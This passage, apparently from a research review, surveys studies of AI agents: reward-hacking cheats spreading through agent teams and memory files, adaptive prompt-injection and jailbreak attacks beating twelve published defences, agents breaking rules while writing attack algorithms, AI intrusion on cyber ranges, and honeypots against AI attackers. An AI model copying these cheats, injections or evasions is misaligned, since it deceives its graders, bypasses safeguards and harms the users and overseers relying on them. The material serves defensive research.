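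The rise from 2% to 23% on tasks across several sites amounts to about ten more tasks out of 48. On three of the five single sites, the notes made the agent perform worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that the notes add little where a site behaves as expected, and that the longer context then hinders the agent. They report an overall rise from 30% to 35%, but weighting the site scores by the number of tasks gives about 34% without notes and 35% with them. The notes may therefore have changed which kinds of site GPT-4.1 succeeded on more than they increased its total number of successes.

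Weaker models benefited more clearly. GPT-4o mini rose from 12% to 18% with notes that GPT-4.1 had gathered, and to 19% with notes it had gathered itself, so it didn't need a stronger model to explore for it. The open model Qwen2.5-14B rose from 17% to 18% with the parameter update, to 20% with notes and to 21% with both. On a test of calling software functions, it rose from 18.5% to 20% with the update and to 22% with notes, but to only 21% with both. All these models are now old, and current ones may need the notes less or use them better.

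Exploration used about 7 million tokens per website, or roughly 39,000 per task when spread over GitLab's 180 tasks. It also takes up to 300 actions on each site that aren't part of any task, so a defender watching for unusual browsing could notice it.

### What passes between agents

Agents that work in teams read one another's output, so one agent's discovery can enter another's context. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how a forbidden shortcut spreads this way. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, all with fixed weights. About four-fifths of the agents ran GPT-5.6 Luna.

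Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so any correct program would fail that test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not finish the task properly. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by writing a program that returned the wrong answer for that one input. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions. Software labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest work.

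When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to follow, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when their instructions included that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions omitted it.

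The cheat could spread because the record seemed to permit it or because the record showed how to do it, and Vaid found evidence for both. The sentence about acceptance encouraged cheating without showing any method, and copying fell from 96% to 68% of agents when the record included a note that an audit had later overturned the approval. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. The labels had a larger effect here than rewards had in Kwon and colleagues' tests of imitation, but some agents still copied cheats that were labeled as bad. Catching one agent's trick therefore does not contain it if other agents can still read how it worked. Vaid proposes testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

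The habit of cheating carried over to new problems in the same conversation, but only weakly to a new agent. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The library of Python code that helped Sonnet 4.6 with Brainfuck had a much larger effect. Working tools may pass between agents more reliably than a willingness to break rules, though nobody has compared the two directly.

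Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule.

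Warnings worked best when they came early. In the networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12%. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record already showed it as accepted. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning, and 2 with two.

Models differed widely. Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's rate of cheating from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rose less, from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but this may not hold for other Anthropic models. Vaid reports that Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied such tricks far more often than GPT-5.5. In their experiments, reinforcement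 learning first amplified the cheating in small open models, whose output then led stronger closed models to cheat. Changing one agent's weights can therefore change how other agents behave, even when their own weights stay the same.

An idea saved in files can survive after every agent's context has been wiped. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put one agent with an unusual cause, such as whale welfare or AI supremacy, into a team of six working on a coding project. They had used an evolutionary search to find instructions that made the cause spread. The first agent could only send messages, but agents that adopted the cause wrote it into their memory files, where it could survive a reset. Harmful causes spread less well than harmless ones. AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or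 GPT-5.4. A short warning in an agent's standing instructions protected it almost completely, and the researchers call the risk real but currently limited. The warnings in Vaid's study came from teammates, often after a cheat had been accepted into the record, which may be why they worked less well.

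## Attacks that respond to a defence

In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiment, a short warning almost completely stopped agents from taking up an unwanted cause. But a warning that stops one message may fail against a version rewritten to get round it. Attacks revised to get round a particular defence are called *adaptive attacks*, and published defences have done far worse against them than in their original tests.

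Most of this research concerns jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a *jailbreak*, a user tries to make a model answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, someone plants instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent serves the attacker instead of its user. When the attacker is a language model, tests of these attacks show how far it can adapt to an obstacle people built to stop it. They also show how well instructions and training protect the model under attack.

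### What a fixed test misses

Developers often test a defence on attacks that people wrote earlier for other systems. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) show that passing such a test can be weak evidence that a defence works. They ran the standard attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks, against GPT-5 Mini. The attack never worked, even with no defence in place, so any defence would have earned a perfect score. An attacker that could revise its text succeeded in 75% of cases.

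A defence can also pass a fixed test by recognising the wording of known attacks. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested PIGuard, a filter that screens what an agent reads, on an agent running GPT-4o mini. No standard attack succeeded, but 28% did after a language model had six rounds to rewrite them. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) attributes such failures to the attacker learning from each failed attempt while the defence usually keeps nothing from the attacks it has met.

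Newer models are still vulnerable to attacks that adapt. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from a public competition succeed against recent Gemini models. The researchers then let 16 cooperating agents revise their attacks, with up to 320 attempts per case between them. These attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 34 of 100 cases, and against each of the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 99. The attackers' goals were mostly harmless actions that the user had not requested, so refusing to do harm was not enough to protect a model. Google switched off the filters that normally surround Gemini, so its commercial products may be harder to attack.

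### Twelve defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. They could use four kinds of attack: search by a language model, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, a method that uses the target's internal calculations (*gradients*), and human competitors. The table shows the main automated attack on each defence. The results for search attacks are for agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

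| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective instruction | Trained attacker | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Trained attacker | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Trained attacker | 100% |
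| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filters text | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters text | Search | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | Search | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filters text | Search | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether text disrupts a hidden test task | Trained attacker | over 80% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | Search | 89% |

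The attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against nine of the 12 defences. PIGuard did best, but it blocked so much harmless text that the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 74% to 39%. Keeping a defence's workings secret gave limited protection. On a different model, Llama 3.3, the search attack beat the defence MELON in 76% of cases without using knowledge of how it worked and in 95% with that knowledge.

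More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes in the human competition. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but the organisers did not tell them which defences were in use. Both people and the search program attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of these, while the program succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the program had a single run. Of the three people who tried all 29, one beat the program, with 75%, and the other two did worse.

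### Fixed weights and trained attackers

In the search attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new versions of an attack, eight at a time, with its weights fixed. Another model rated each result from 1 to 10. Software stored the attempts in a database, kept the best ones of different lengths and styles, and chose which to show Gemini in the next round. Part of the selection happened outside Gemini's context, so the success rates measure the performance of Gemini and this harness together.

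The query counts suggest that some of these successes needed little learning. When Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching protected an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful case took 14 queries. The attacker tried eight versions a round, so it had seen only one round of results by then. Against GPT-5 Mini, the medians ranged from 38 to 110 queries, which gave the attacker more results to learn from. Only a matched run without memory could show how much that learning helped.

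The trained attacker was a model without safety training. It made five attempts per session and saw the target's reply and a score after each one. Reinforcement learning then updated its weights, using 32 sessions for each example. The attacker could therefore learn from its context within a session and through its weights between sessions. Against Data Sentinel, it did poorly at first but improved sharply after a few updates. Five attempts with the original weights were evidently too few, though a search with hundreds of attempts might have been enough.

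The paper's results do not show whether search or training works better. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, so they used the attack they judged most likely to work. They tested eight defences with search and human attackers, and the other four with a trained attacker. The targets also differed, with most of the search attacks aimed at agents using tools and the trained attackers used mainly against models answering a single prompt.

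Ma and colleagues made a more direct comparison by giving each attacker the same number of trials against the target. Their search used Gemini 3.1 Pro with fixed weights, and its only feedback was how often each version of the attack text succeeded. With no defence, the search succeeded 52.4% of the time, compared with 23.1% for the best of four earlier methods, two of which train an attacker by reinforcement learning. Against PIGuard, the figures were 28.0% and 18.1%. An earlier method did better than the search only against DRIFT, a defence that restricts an agent's actions. However, the comparison favoured the search, because its initial texts included some from one of the trained attackers, and the small number of trials gave those attackers little to learn from.

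With a larger query budget and enough cases to attack, training can take fewer queries overall than search. The trained attacker in *PISmith* (2026) used 15,000 queries in training and, judging by the query ratios in the paper, about ten more for each case it attacked. Three search methods needed no training but used 44 to 114 queries per case, and they succeeded much less often. By these figures, training starts to save queries at about 140 to 440 cases, depending on the search method. The trade-off resembles the one between notes and training in Wang, Gandhi and colleagues' study.

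The gap between the two approaches also depends on the target. *Learning to Inject* (2026) found Nasr and colleagues' kind of search competitive with a trained attacker on small models of about 4 billion parameters, which are relatively easy to attack. Stronger targets can require retraining, at least when the attacker is small. In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to jailbreak other models over several turns of conversation. An attacker trained only against a small Llama model was not strong enough for GPT-5.4, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-oss-120B. After they trained a separate attacker against each of these four, first attempts succeeded 59.6% of the time on average. A much stronger fixed-weight attacker might not have needed the training.

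Files can also give agents some of the improvement that training would. In Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, the attacking agents could start with a file of strategies that had worked before. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target and a limit of 150 attempts per case, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 65% of cases when the file stayed empty and 95% when software added a new strategy after successful attacks. The rate for a weaker attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rose from 9% to 39%. New copies of an agent could start with the finished file.

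Prepared strategy files probably cannot make up for every difference between models. With such a file and 150 attempts, Argon got past another copy of Argon in 13% of cases, while six weaker attackers succeeded in between 0% and about 3%.

### Protecting the model under attack

Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO all change the context of the model under attack to help it resist. They did little against an attacker that could respond to them. A search attack succeeded in 100% of cases against an unprotected agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 99% with Spotlighting and in 95% with Prompt Sandwiching. The median number of queries rose only from 13 to 14.

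GPT-5 Mini was a partial exception. Spotlighting lowered the attacker's success on it from 75% to 47%, which is probably too large a drop to be chance. Nasr and colleagues expect that a bigger budget would raise success on this model too. In the human competition, a larger share of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting than without it on four of six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the share rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. This is weak evidence that Spotlighting did harm, because the comparison used a single scenario and competitors could reuse tricks from other challenges.

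Protective training also had less effect than fixed tests had suggested. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 trained to ignore planted instructions. The training reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack from 35% to 5%, but search still succeeded in 96% of cases, compared with 100% on the original Llama. The median number of queries rose from 14 to 37, so the training mainly delayed the attacker. Circuit Breakers and StruQ failed in every case.

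Training against a changing opponent seems to work better. The defence in *CoDeL* (2026) is trained against attacks that evolve alongside it. Two unfamiliar adaptive attackers succeeded against it 8.1% and 12.4% of the time, compared with 18.9% and 17.5% against MetaSecAlign. Newer weights can also help a great deal. Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted a swarm of agents in 1% of cases and Gemini 4 Argon resisted the same swarm in 66%, although the two models differ in much more than their protective training.

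Warnings still have some value against a limited attacker. *EVOMAL* (2026) examines planted text that leads self-improving coding agents to send out data. A protective instruction reduced the attack's success rate from 41.8% to 0.7%, and still worked when researchers rewrote the planted text to evade it. They did not test an attacker that knew the exact instruction and could keep revising the text in response. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested failed against that kind of attacker.

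These results matter for any agent whose weights contain a weakness that defenders can exploit. Suppose a certain style of planted text reliably distracts an intruding agent, and defenders set it as a trap inside a network. The agent may recognise the trap and write itself a note, or its operator may add a warning to its instructions. Either could work against that text, but defenders who can test new versions will probably find one that works despite the warning. Every copy with the same weights has the same weakness, and giving them all the note doesn't remove it. A lasting repair would require different weights or a harness that limits what the agent can do.

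Defenders can't learn from an intruder which traps nearly worked, so they would have to test traps on their own copy of the model. They could do this with an open-weight model or a commercial one that they can identify. Otherwise, they would have to hope that text developed on one model works on another. Kurakin and colleagues note that attacks by trained attackers appear to transfer reasonably well.

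The harness is the more reliable place for a fix, since limits on actions held up better than attempts to recognise malicious text. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted, because their attacks would have been guaranteed to fail in most scenarios. Ma and colleagues tested some broadly similar defences. Progent and DRIFT restrict an agent to actions that fit the user's request, while CaMeL and ROPE track where information came from and stop untrusted information from triggering important actions. Attacks against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE succeeded at most 11% of the time in every category of task. *APEX* (2026) reports a 0% attack success rate on two benchmarks for a defence that acts when an agent carries out an action, though the adaptive tests were its developers' own.

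Such limits make an agent less useful. DRIFT lowered success on ordinary tasks by 18 points with GPT-4o mini and 25 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, while Progent and ROPE lowered it by at most 7. The limits depend on knowing in advance what the agent should do. An intruder exploring an unfamiliar system has to choose its next step based on what it reads, so the limits would probably hamper it more than they would an office assistant.

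### Agents that do the research themselves

In these studies, the language model did a narrow job inside a search loop that people had designed. Coding agents can do more of the work by reading a defence's code, writing an attack program, running it and revising it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on defences that aim to stop small changes to a picture from making an image classifier mislabel it. The benchmark has 51 implementations of published defences, mostly in untidy research code, and 24 rewritten as clear exercises for students. An agent breaks a defence if it reduces the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

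The March 2025 scores in the table come from the original paper. The July scores come from the conference version by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), and nobody appears to have published newer scores.

| Date | Agent | Student exercises | Published defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| July 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
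| July 2025 | Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

Many of the early failures had little to do with the strength of the defence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 published defences running in a form that could be attacked. No model broke any of the 16 that used an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that the old version lacks. As in ARC Prize's games, training had given the models habits that did not fit the task. Even giving them a published paper on how to break the defence did not significantly improve the results. These failures are poor evidence about current agents, which are much better at running code and correcting their mistakes.

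The agents in *Claudini* (March 2026, since revised) wrote new algorithms for generating attacks, instead of attacking one defence at a time. Claude Opus 4.6 started with a library of 33 existing algorithms and their results. It wrote a new version, tested it, read the result and tried again, for about 100 experiments per run. Its weights stayed fixed.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model that checks messages for dangerous content. The agent's best algorithm got 80% of 40 dangerous requests it had not seen past the check, compared with 48% for the best existing algorithm. A separate run reached 75%, so the first result was not just luck. The agent developed other algorithms on unrelated models, and the best of these succeeded in 100% of 50 test cases against the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign. The best existing method succeeded in 82%, even after a tuning program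 had adjusted its settings.

Most of the progress came from combining and tuning known methods, and new ideas were rare. On a practice task, the agent reduced its error score to 0.12 with the library, but only to 2.12 when it started with one older method and internet access. Much of its advantage therefore came from knowledge that people had already written down. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, did about as well as Opus, so this skill is not limited to one company's models.

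The agents also resorted to reward hacking. One Claude run exhausted its legitimate ideas, then began breaking the rules on attack length and trying many random starting points. This improved the score it was optimizing but not its results on new cases. GPT-5.5 found an unintended shortcut within eight attempts, and the researchers told it to stop using the shortcut.

### Attempts and feedback

The studies gave their attackers very different amounts of help.

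| Study | Attacker's weights | Access to the target | Feedback | Limit on attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, search | Fixed | Queries only | Target's output, a rating, and filters' confidence scores | 800 per case |
| Nasr and colleagues, training | Updated | Queries and a description of the defence | Target's output and a score, often based on its output probabilities | 5 per session, 32 sessions per example |
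| Kurakin and colleagues | Fixed | Queries only | Target's actions and a score with partial credit | 320 per case |
| Ma and colleagues | Fixed | Queries only | Number of successes | 6 rounds per attack goal |
| Carlini and colleagues | Fixed | Full code and model | Classifier's accuracy | None |
| *Claudini* | Fixed | Full model, including gradients | Error score | About 100 experiments per run |

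*Claudini*'s results apply directly only to models whose weights the attacker has. An algorithm developed on one model can work on another, but running it requires the new model's gradients, which companies that keep their weights private don't provide. The results from search apply more widely, because anyone who can query a system can attempt the same kind of search.

Attacks that researchers call "adaptive" also vary widely in effort. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) allows ten rounds of queries. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), a simple automated attacker with five queries per case never succeeded, but that is weak evidence of what would happen with hundreds of attempts. Against Gemini 4 Argon, Kurakin and colleagues' strongest attacker succeeded in 13% of cases within 150 attempts and 34% within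 320, with no sign that the rate had levelled off.

For the same reason, defenders can gain a lot by restricting attempts and hiding results. None of these studies penalised failed attempts, although each failure on a live system risks detection. Even a few attempts can be enough, however, if the attacker knows the defence. In *CAITLYN* (2026), an attacker that could read a filter's rules had five attempts to rewrite each of 113 blocked attacks, and received only a yes or no after each attempt. It got 38 through. Rewording could not have helped another 50, because the filter matched exact text that those attacks needed to reach their target.

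## Computer networks with traps and active defenders

A failed attack inside a company's network can alert security staff, who may then cut off the intruder's access. Several prominent tests of AI hacking leave out this risk, as the tests of jailbreaks and prompt injections did. A high score on one of these hacking tests means an agent can find its way through a network, but not necessarily while someone is trying to stop it.

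### Cyber ranges without defenders

The simplest tests of hacking skill are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which an agent must find text hidden on a computer. A *cyber range* is a simulated network of many computers. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk from February 2025, a staff member of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that ranges require longer reasoning. An agent has to back out of dead ends and use what it learns in one part of the network in another.

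AISI is a government body that tests advanced AI models. One of its cyber ranges, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploration to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control systems, and a third, Zero Energy, is newer and much better protected.

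The table shows how often models completed each range. The April figures come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and the May figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The December results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and the run counts come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

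| Date (2026) | Range | Model | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
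| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for actions that would set off an alert. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

Agents could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on these two ranges, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. In work with the company Irregular, AISI found that recent models can productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger. Many earlier models soon stopped making progress because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. A test with a small budget can therefore badly underestimate how far a current agent can adapt.

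The two versions of Mythos Preview have different weights. The rise from 3 to 6 successes in ten attempts could easily be chance, but the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

### Zero Energy

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates a fictional company doing sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The company keeps its corporate, management and research systems separate. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that automatically guards individual machines. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberately weak path. The agents started with a connection to the network but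 no account on it. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave them no other help.

GPT-6.2 Astra's medians were 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168. Its fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's medians were 42.6 hours and $429.

AISI reported that the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned on different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. None of its earlier ranges had produced this behaviour. It closely resembles how Astra worked out the rules of ARC-AGI-3's games, but here the obstacles were protections that professionals use against real intruders. The weights presumably stayed fixed during each run, so anything an agent learned about the network came from its context and files.

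GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so newer weights probably made the difference. Sol might still have done better with a larger budget or a different harness, since AISI notes that either could improve results on the range.

Several conditions favoured the attackers. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team watched for alerts, and no person or AI responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked patches released from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, and OpenAI's usual safeguards against hacking were switched off. The result is therefore best read as applying to a carefully configured network that nobody is watching.

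### The same attacker with and without defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, April 2026) tested the same attacker in the same networks with and without active defenders. The attacker, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, had 60 minutes to collect flags from the machines. The defenders, also language model agents, knew the network's layout, had administrator access, and could block connections, stop suspicious programs, change passwords, isolate machines or set up decoys.

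The table shows how many flags the attacker collected when the defenders also ran Opus 4.6.

| Defence | 6 machines | 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

A defender on a single machine barely helped in the larger network. In the smaller network, the attacker found its first target closed and entered through a second server with the same weakness. Defense worked when it covered every machine, which a single defender with access to the whole network could do for less than $3 per session.

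Most of this success seems to have come from closing the network early. The defenders with full coverage blocked connections to every machine before the attacker could establish itself, so they did not have to find and pursue an intruder already inside. A flag count also doesn't show whether ordinary users could still have reached the servers, and one defender on a web server blocked its own access.

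*ZERO-APT* (2026) describes a design that tests detection more directly. Its AI defender sees only the system logs, sometimes mixed with records of normal activity, not the attacker's plans or commands.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used two more complex professional exercises. These had no time limit, and the defender had a 30-minute head start. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took over all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when Opus defended them. In a company network, the Opus defender reduced the number of captured machines by 45% and slowed the attacker by a factor of three. A smaller defending model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker ten times faster in the company network, but it left the passwords unchanged and locked itself out. The attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

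Opus 4.6 is now an old model, and an hour is much less than the Astra models needed for Zero Energy. Nobody appears to have published a test of either Astra model against defenders who respond.

Built-in security controls can also stop agents without anyone watching. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests whether agents can keep their access to a system after breaking in. Its September results cover 128 tasks, with three attempts per task and the systems' normal controls switched on. The controls reduced success by 13.3 to 29.7 percentage points, to between 5.5% and 13.3%. Agents rarely tried a different approach when a security policy blocked a command. They often mistook the refusal for an ordinary error and repeated the command with small changes until the session ended.

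The controls did not indicate what would be allowed. But the agents in Zero Energy also faced strict controls, and ran experiments to understand them. The failures in *CyberPersistBench* may therefore be specific to particular models, or caused by the simple harness that all of them used. Adding a line of instructions to explain what such refusals mean would be an easy way to find out.

### Traps that agents notice

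Defenders also use deception. A *honeypot* is a decoy system that looks useful to an intruder, and a *canary credential* is a fake password or key that raises an alarm when someone uses it. Legitimate users have little reason to use either, so any use is suspicious.

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) adapted this idea to language models. Its system, Mantis, sets up decoys whose replies contain instructions meant to mislead an attacking agent. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) added methods that exploit the models' biases, limited memory and handling of unusual text. Some methods hide valuable systems behind misleading information, some lure agents into revealing themselves, and others trap agents in loops. The researchers tested the methods on 11 practice machines built for capture-the-flag exercises.

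These traps seem to have little effect on current models. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 13 traps based on the two earlier projects and tested them on newer agents. Across six models, the traps influenced an average of fewer than 20% of the first 20 steps. It then placed all 13 traps around 15 web applications with known weaknesses and compared them with three interactive decoys. Each agent had three runs per application, with up to 200 tool calls per run. The table shows how many of the 15 real applications each agent broke into at least once.

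| Attacker | No defence | 13 fixed traps | Cowrie | HoneyLLMd | AgentSnare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 13 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 11 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The fixed traps did not reduce any agent's total. According to their records, the agents noticed the traps but soon moved on. They ignored six because the contents had nothing to do with what they were investigating, and dropped five after one or two checks. The other two contained oddly written text meant to confuse the agents, who converted it to its normal form and continued with an attack that already worked. Wang and colleagues did not run the traps on older models, so it isn't clear how much of the traps' failure is due to better models and how much to differences between the tests.

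A trap also has to lie where the agent will go. In *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a model with 9.7 billion parameters ignored every decoy placed beside a real leaked key and used the real key to take the protected records in both runs with decoys. A larger experiment compared an unprotected service, one with the leak closed, and one with the leaked key replaced by a canary key. A 4-billion-parameter model stole records in all 20 sessions with the original leak and in none of the 40 sessions with one of the two protections. The service identified the attacker through the canary key in 19 of 20 sessions and then blocked it. Closing the leak was enough to prevent the theft, so the trap's added benefit was detecting the attacker.

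The canary key also caught a legitimate agent. The agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it found the fake one, chose it instead, and lost its access. Companies that let AI agents use their systems may therefore get more false alarms from such traps.

### Decoys that respond to the agent

AgentSnare does better than the fixed traps because its decoy grows as the agent explores. AgentSnare advertises a fake maintenance computer next to the real application. When the agent opens a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model writes one that fits what the agent has been looking for. Other software records every invented fact, so if one file mentions a database account, that account will be there when the agent looks for it.

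The agents used about half of their tool calls on the decoy. Of the 724 times they reported success, 648 relied on evidence from it. The real applications stayed unchanged and reachable, so the decoy protected them by using up time and giving the agents false results. An agent allowed millions of tokens might run out of things to try on the decoy and return to the real application. Wang and colleagues limited agents to 200 calls, so their results do not rule this out.

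The decoy worked better when its invented facts stayed consistent. In a separate test, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash broke into 6 of 15 applications when they had no defence, 4 when GPT-6 Luna made up the decoy's replies one at a time, and 1 when GPT-6 Luna also used the record of earlier facts.

Defenders can also plan such a decoy in advance. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes honeypots that lure attackers into an isolated stand-in for the real system. A language model plans the honeypots from an application's source code, and the plans stay fixed once the defence is running. Such honeypots don't reduce an agent's ability to attack, so they work only as long as the agent mistakes the stand-in for the real system.

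### Warning an agent about traps

Information in the context can make an agent much better at recognising ordinary honeypots. *Rouxii* (2026) gave attacking agents a list of signs that reveal decoys and compared them with agents that had no list in matching scenarios. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that the share of open-source honeypots the agents identified correctly rose from 19% to 97%. Anyone can copy such a list to a new agent. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) studies the next step, in which an attacker estimates which machines are decoys and considers this when choosing targets.

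The warning was much less useful against AgentSnare. Wang and colleagues tested their decoy on the Rouxii system, with GPT-5.4 choosing its actions. When warned, Rouxii spent 39.6% of its tool calls on the decoy, compared with 37.7% without the warning. It did become more careful about what it reported, as the share of its success reports based on decoy evidence fell from 96.5% to 77.6%. It broke into none of the real applications, compared with three when there was no defence. Three is a small baseline, so this result is only limited evidence that AgentSnare still protects against a warned attacker.

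Ordinary honeypots have known features that can be listed. AgentSnare generates new contents for each attack, so the agent has to judge whether a plausible system is real. More general advice might help, such as checking every discovery against the original target before relying on it, but giving the agent a list of known decoys does not test whether such advice works.

*Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, gives a more optimistic view of deception in general. It compares 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 human security testers and concludes that decoys still work on AI, though for different reasons than on people. This is compatible with the failure of the fixed traps, because a decoy can influence one decision without changing the outcome of an attack. Planted instructions are probably the least durable form of deception because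 developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist them, as *Say Shibboleth* notes. Reworded versions may still get through.

There is little evidence on whether agents learn from being trapped. Wang and colleagues' three runs per application were independent, and Ghifiardi's agents started a new conversation for each session of the main experiment. An agent that kept notes might avoid the same decoy next time, especially if it learned that its earlier report of success had been wrong. It might also become suspicious of real systems and waste time checking them. Researchers could test this by giving one group of agents its notes from earlier attempts, wiping the other group's memory, and changing the decoy for half of each group.

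### Networks that change during an attack

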